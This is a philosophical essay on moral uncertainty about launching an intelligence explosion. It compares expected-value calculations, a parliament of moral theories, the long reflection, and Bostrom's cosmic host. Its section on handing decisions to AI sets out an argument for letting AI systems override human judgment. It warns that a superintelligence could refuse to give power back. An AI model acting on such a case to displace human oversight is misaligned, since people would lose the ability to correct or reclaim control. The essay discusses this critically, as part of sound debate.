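| Start now | −8,000 | 7,999,992,000 | 799,992,000 |
| Start after tests | −80 | 7,199,999,920 | 719,999,920 |
| Never start | 0 | 0 | 0 |

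The minister should start now, by a wide margin. Even a credence of one in 100,000 would make that the best option, and one in ten million would be enough if process value were worth a trillion lives instead of eight billion. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism, because a theory can dominate the decision just because the stakes would be enormous if it were true. Ignoring very small credences wouldn't help the minister, since her credence is 10%.

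Fanaticism can also count against the machines. If she gives 1% credence to a theory on which exposing people to deadly risks for nobody's benefit is infinitely wrong, that theory would rule out both ways of starting. If she also gives 1% to a theory on which the explosion is infinitely valuable, the sum is undefined.

The table also assumes that a life is worth the same on both theories. This is natural here, because someone who believes in process value also cares about people and can say how many lives she thinks the explosion is worth. But it doesn't follow from either theory that the two share a scale. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, suggest that many theories do share a scale that isn't specific to any one of them. Other philosophers doubt that value can be compared across theories, even in principle.

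One could instead give the theories equal influence, before weighting them by her credences, by scoring the best option on each theory as 1 and the worst as 0. If only individuals count, never starting scores 1, starting after tests 0.99 and starting now 0. If the process counts too, never starting scores 0, starting after tests about 0.9 and starting now 1. After weighting, starting after tests gets 0.981, never starting 0.9 and starting now 0.1. So a different scale gives a different answer, although her moral beliefs haven't changed.

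Oddly, adding an option that nobody would choose can change how this method ranks the others. Suppose we add a reckless way of starting now, which would kill eight million people and produce nothing extra. The 8,000 deaths then look small compared with the worst option, so the original way of starting now rises to about 0.999 and beats starting after tests, at 0.990. Newberry and Ord mention this kind of conflict with the usual principles of rational choice as a drawback of such rescaling.

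### A parliament of moral theories

Bostrom (2009) proposed a different approach, which he and Toby Ord had been developing. The minister imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it, and the delegates bargain before they vote. In her case, 90 delegates care only about individuals and ten also care about the process. Bostrom described the parliament as a metaphor that wasn't "literally and exactly correct".

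Newberry and Ord suggest that the delegates bargain as though each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes. If everyone voted for their favourite, never starting would have a 90% chance of winning and starting now would have a 10% chance. The 90 would expect 800 deaths, and the ten would expect a tenth of the explosion. Both groups do better by agreeing to start after tests, which means 80 deaths and nine tenths of the explosion. So all 100 vote to start after tests, and the minister follows their vote.

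Raising the value of the explosion from eight billion lives to eight trillion would change nothing, because the ten delegates would still have only ten votes. Risk does matter, because if starting after tests would cause 1,000 expected deaths, the 90 would prefer the lottery and reject the deal.

In that case the minister wouldn't really draw lots. The delegates only have to believe that she will. Newberry and Ord want her to choose whatever gets the most votes, so that she never does something almost every delegate rejects. But this means the 90 give up something to avoid a lottery that will never take place, when they could have outvoted the ten and prevented all 80 deaths.

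A defender can compare those deaths to an insurance premium. People reasonably pay to guard against possibilities they think unlikely, and being wrong about morality is one such possibility. But people usually pay their own premiums, whereas the minister would be insuring herself against a moral mistake with the lives of 80 people who may not share her doubts. Any of the 90 who believe in rights might refuse the bargain for that reason.

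The parliament can also make a series of decisions that is worse on every theory. Suppose three theories have equal credence and the delegates vote on three proposals, one at a time. Each proposal is a gain of 1 on two theories and a loss of 3 on the third, and a different theory loses each time. All three proposals pass by two to one, and the combined result is a loss of 1 on each theory's own scale. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, finds the same kind of problem in several methods that avoid comparing value between theories.

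The delegates could prevent this by considering all three proposals together and trading votes. But applying this approach fully would require them to settle every decision of the minister's life at a single sitting, which nobody could do. Newberry and Ord also cite Nick Beckstead's finding that any method for handling uncertainty about facts will be too reckless, too timid or inconsistent across choices. A method for handling moral uncertainty may likewise be unable to avoid fanaticism without some such defect.

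Even the result of a single vote depends on rules that nobody has settled, such as how delegates may bargain and which options they may consider. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, use the mathematical theory of bargaining to make the idea more precise. But delegates need something to bargain over. If the only options were starting now and never starting, the 90 would win, however much was at stake for the ten.

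### Keeping options open

The minister might prefer to put off the decision until people know more about ethics. Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a similar delay for humanity as a whole, called the "long reflection". MacAskill, writing for the research organisation Forethought, describes it as a stable state in which humanity is safe from calamity and debates what the best kind of society would be. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, collects suggestions for how long it might take, ranging from centuries to millions of years. During that time, people would avoid irreversible steps such as spreading to other stars.

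Waiting to decide suits someone who sees a 10% chance that large-scale processes have value beyond their effects on people, provided that an explosion remains possible. If the machines could run for a billion years, she would lose almost nothing by thinking for a thousand years first. Banning them permanently would violate this policy as much as starting them recklessly.

But waiting may also lead to deaths that could have been prevented. At the death rate behind Bostrom's argument for an early launch, about 62 billion people would die during a thousand years of reflection, and superintelligence might have saved most of them. Someone who counts only people alive now has little reason to accept such a delay. Keeping options open therefore favours moral views on which a thousand years hardly matter.

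Supporters can reply that the long reflection needn't stop medicine. Doctors could go on treating cancer, and perhaps ageing, with AI that falls well short of superintelligence. The number of people harmed by the delay depends on how far doctors could get, which nobody knows.

Somebody would also have to enforce the delay, because one company that sent machines to another star could end it for everyone. But enforcement might close off the options the delay was meant to keep open. In the draft paper *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) warns that institutions able to police AI worldwide might try to extend their own mandates. He adds that the world could lose its ability to change long before anyone noticed, much as a supertanker keeps moving after its engine has failed.

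Isolation might also make people worse at thinking. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that competition rewards people for getting things right, and its author knows of no great advance that Japan made during the centuries when it shut out most foreigners. The paper also considers the reply that moral progress may not need that pressure, because facts about the world don't by themselves show what people ought to do. But that reply makes it harder to see how a thousand years of reflection would settle the matter. Sidgwick and Moore agreed on the relevant facts about the unseen valley, and more than a century later philosophers still disagree about which of them was right.

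Robin Hanson calls the long reflection a spectacularly bad idea. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* attributes this to a difference in values, arguing that he doesn't particularly want the far future to be good by present human standards and so sees the costs of the delay without much of the benefit.

### Leaving the question to AI systems

AI might shorten the wait by doing the philosophy for us. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) supports this in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a personal guest essay that Forethought published in June. The essay argues that people should eventually let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions, because those systems could be more virtuous, more intelligent and much faster than we are.

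Under the essay's conditions, the systems would have to be free of hidden aims, good at philosophy, consistent, and willing to change their values when they met a better argument. They should also have shown good judgement in less important work, such as running a company. If they found that there were moral truths, they would act on them; otherwise, they would follow a parliament of the theories that people would accept after ideal reflection.

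Bentham's Bulldog illustrates this with an imagined parliament in which half the delegates support the total view, 30% hold a person-affecting view, and 20% think that adding a happy life is good only if it is happy enough. All three theories are about welfare, so no delegate represents the view that processes have value of their own. This is only an example, but it shows how much the outcome could depend on who chooses which theories to include.

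The essay's reply to the worry about mistakes is that humans make them too. Past societies thought slavery was acceptable, and people today give little thought to the suffering of wild animals. Bentham's Bulldog also doubts that advice from AI would be enough, since people often ignore moral advice they dislike, and compares letting humans overrule wiser machines to letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

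That comparison assumes we can tell who the better player is, as anyone who knows the rules can after a game of chess. But there is no agreed way to tell who has won an argument about the value of an unseen valley. The essay suggests asking professional philosophers whether the systems are better at philosophy than the best humans. If those philosophers share a mistake, they may give the highest marks to a system that shares it. *The Long (Self-)Correction* similarly says that people in general are bad at philosophy and don't realise how bad they are.

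If an AI judges every argument by its starting assumptions, a mistaken assumption might never be corrected. Suppose a company trains an AI to treat welfare as the only thing that matters. However long it reflected, it could keep rejecting the idea that large-scale processes have value of their own. Another company, whose engineers find intelligence explosions thrilling, could build an AI that always accepts that idea, and both AIs might sincerely report that they had kept an open mind.

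A little evidence suggests that the values a model starts with persist. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a discussion from early 2026, reports tests in which researchers gave language models written principles meant to change their outlook. Different families of models settled on different positions, and their human-centred leanings were hard to shift. These are early results from a few models, and future systems may be better at revising their values. But the results suggest that we can't assume reflection will remove the values instilled in training.

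Bentham's Bulldog suggests that governments could require AI systems from several companies to agree before acting, and could keep a legal procedure for taking power back. Agreement would mean less if the systems had all learned from mostly the same books and websites, and the legal procedure would work only if the systems obeyed it. Bentham's Bulldog also argues that leaving power with humans isn't obviously safer than giving it to AI that might hand it back. But humans who keep power now can still give it to AI later, whereas a superintelligence could refuse to return it and nobody could force it to.

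We cannot ask superintelligent advisers whether to have an intelligence explosion if only an explosion can produce them. We could ask today's systems, or somewhat better ones, but Bentham's Bulldog would trust AI with most decisions only once it was immensely more capable than people. By then the explosion might be over. The AIs it produced might also be biased in judging its value, just as humans are biased in judging the evolution that produced them.

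### Values that would survive self-improvement

Developers might instead look for values that a community of AI systems would keep on its own, since values that people impose may not survive after the systems have redesigned themselves many times. Almost any such community would have a reason to avoid destroying itself, for example with weapons based on physics that nobody has discovered yet. It would therefore need ways to settle conflicts and to make sure that each new generation stayed careful, and those habits might last because the machines themselves needed them.

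People could benefit as well. If many of the machines were sentient and wanted to go on living, each might fear that later, more powerful machines would ignore its interests. A rule protecting only the cleverest machines wouldn't reassure them, since even the cleverest might eventually be among the simplest. The safest rule for each of them would protect every sentient being, including us. In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) similarly suggests that a superintelligence might treat humans well in the hope that its successors would treat it well.

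This argument has gaps even as a prediction. The machines might not be sentient, or the sentient ones might lose power to others. It also doesn't cover the period before such a community exists, when people may be in the most danger.

More importantly, it concerns which values would last, not which are correct. Hereditary monarchy lasted for thousands of years in many parts of the world, partly because kings had armies and wanted their sons to succeed them. That doesn't show it was a just way to choose a ruler. If a community of machines protected itself for a billion years, we would learn that self-protection is an aim that lasts, but the minister would have no more reason than before to think the machines' progress was good for its own sake.

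### Norms from elsewhere in the universe

In a 2024 draft, Bostrom argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning one or more beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. They might be advanced alien civilisations, the operators of a simulation in which we live, or a god. They might also have norms, as countries do, and he thinks we should build superintelligence that respects those norms.

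He gives several moral reasons for this. Such norms might be part of what morality is. Or we might owe the host some deference, as a passenger in a sleeping compartment should leave the window open if everyone else has asked for that, even if he is strong enough to shut it. And if there are moral truths, beings who know far more than we do about everything else may know more about them too.

The last reason could help the minister most. If she learned that a thousand ancient civilisations had independently concluded that intelligence explosions are valuable in themselves, she should probably raise her credence above 10%. But she doesn't know whether any such civilisations would find these explosions valuable, find them vulgar, or think the question is confused. Until she has evidence about their views, the possibility that they exist gives her no reason to change her credence.

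Bostrom's argument also depends on many assumptions. *What can we say about the cosmic host* lists several, including that such civilisations can coordinate, that they have stable preferences about the universe at large, that these preferences bind us, and that a superintelligence could discover them. If there were five such assumptions and each was 80% likely given the others, the chance that all five were true would be about a third. The discussion also calls a rule domination, not a norm, if it holds only because the strong can impose it on the weak. We might have to obey such a rule, but intelligence explosions would not be good just because a powerful civilisation liked them.

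The same discussion suggests some principles that very different civilisations might accept: holding accurate beliefs, giving weight to all moral patients, prioritising the prevention of extreme suffering, cooperating, and preferring reversible options. These are guesses, and they resemble what a thoughtful person on Earth might already believe. They would support testing the machines before starting them. But the principles about moral patients and suffering concern individuals, and none of the five implies that an explosion among unfeeling machines is worth a single life.
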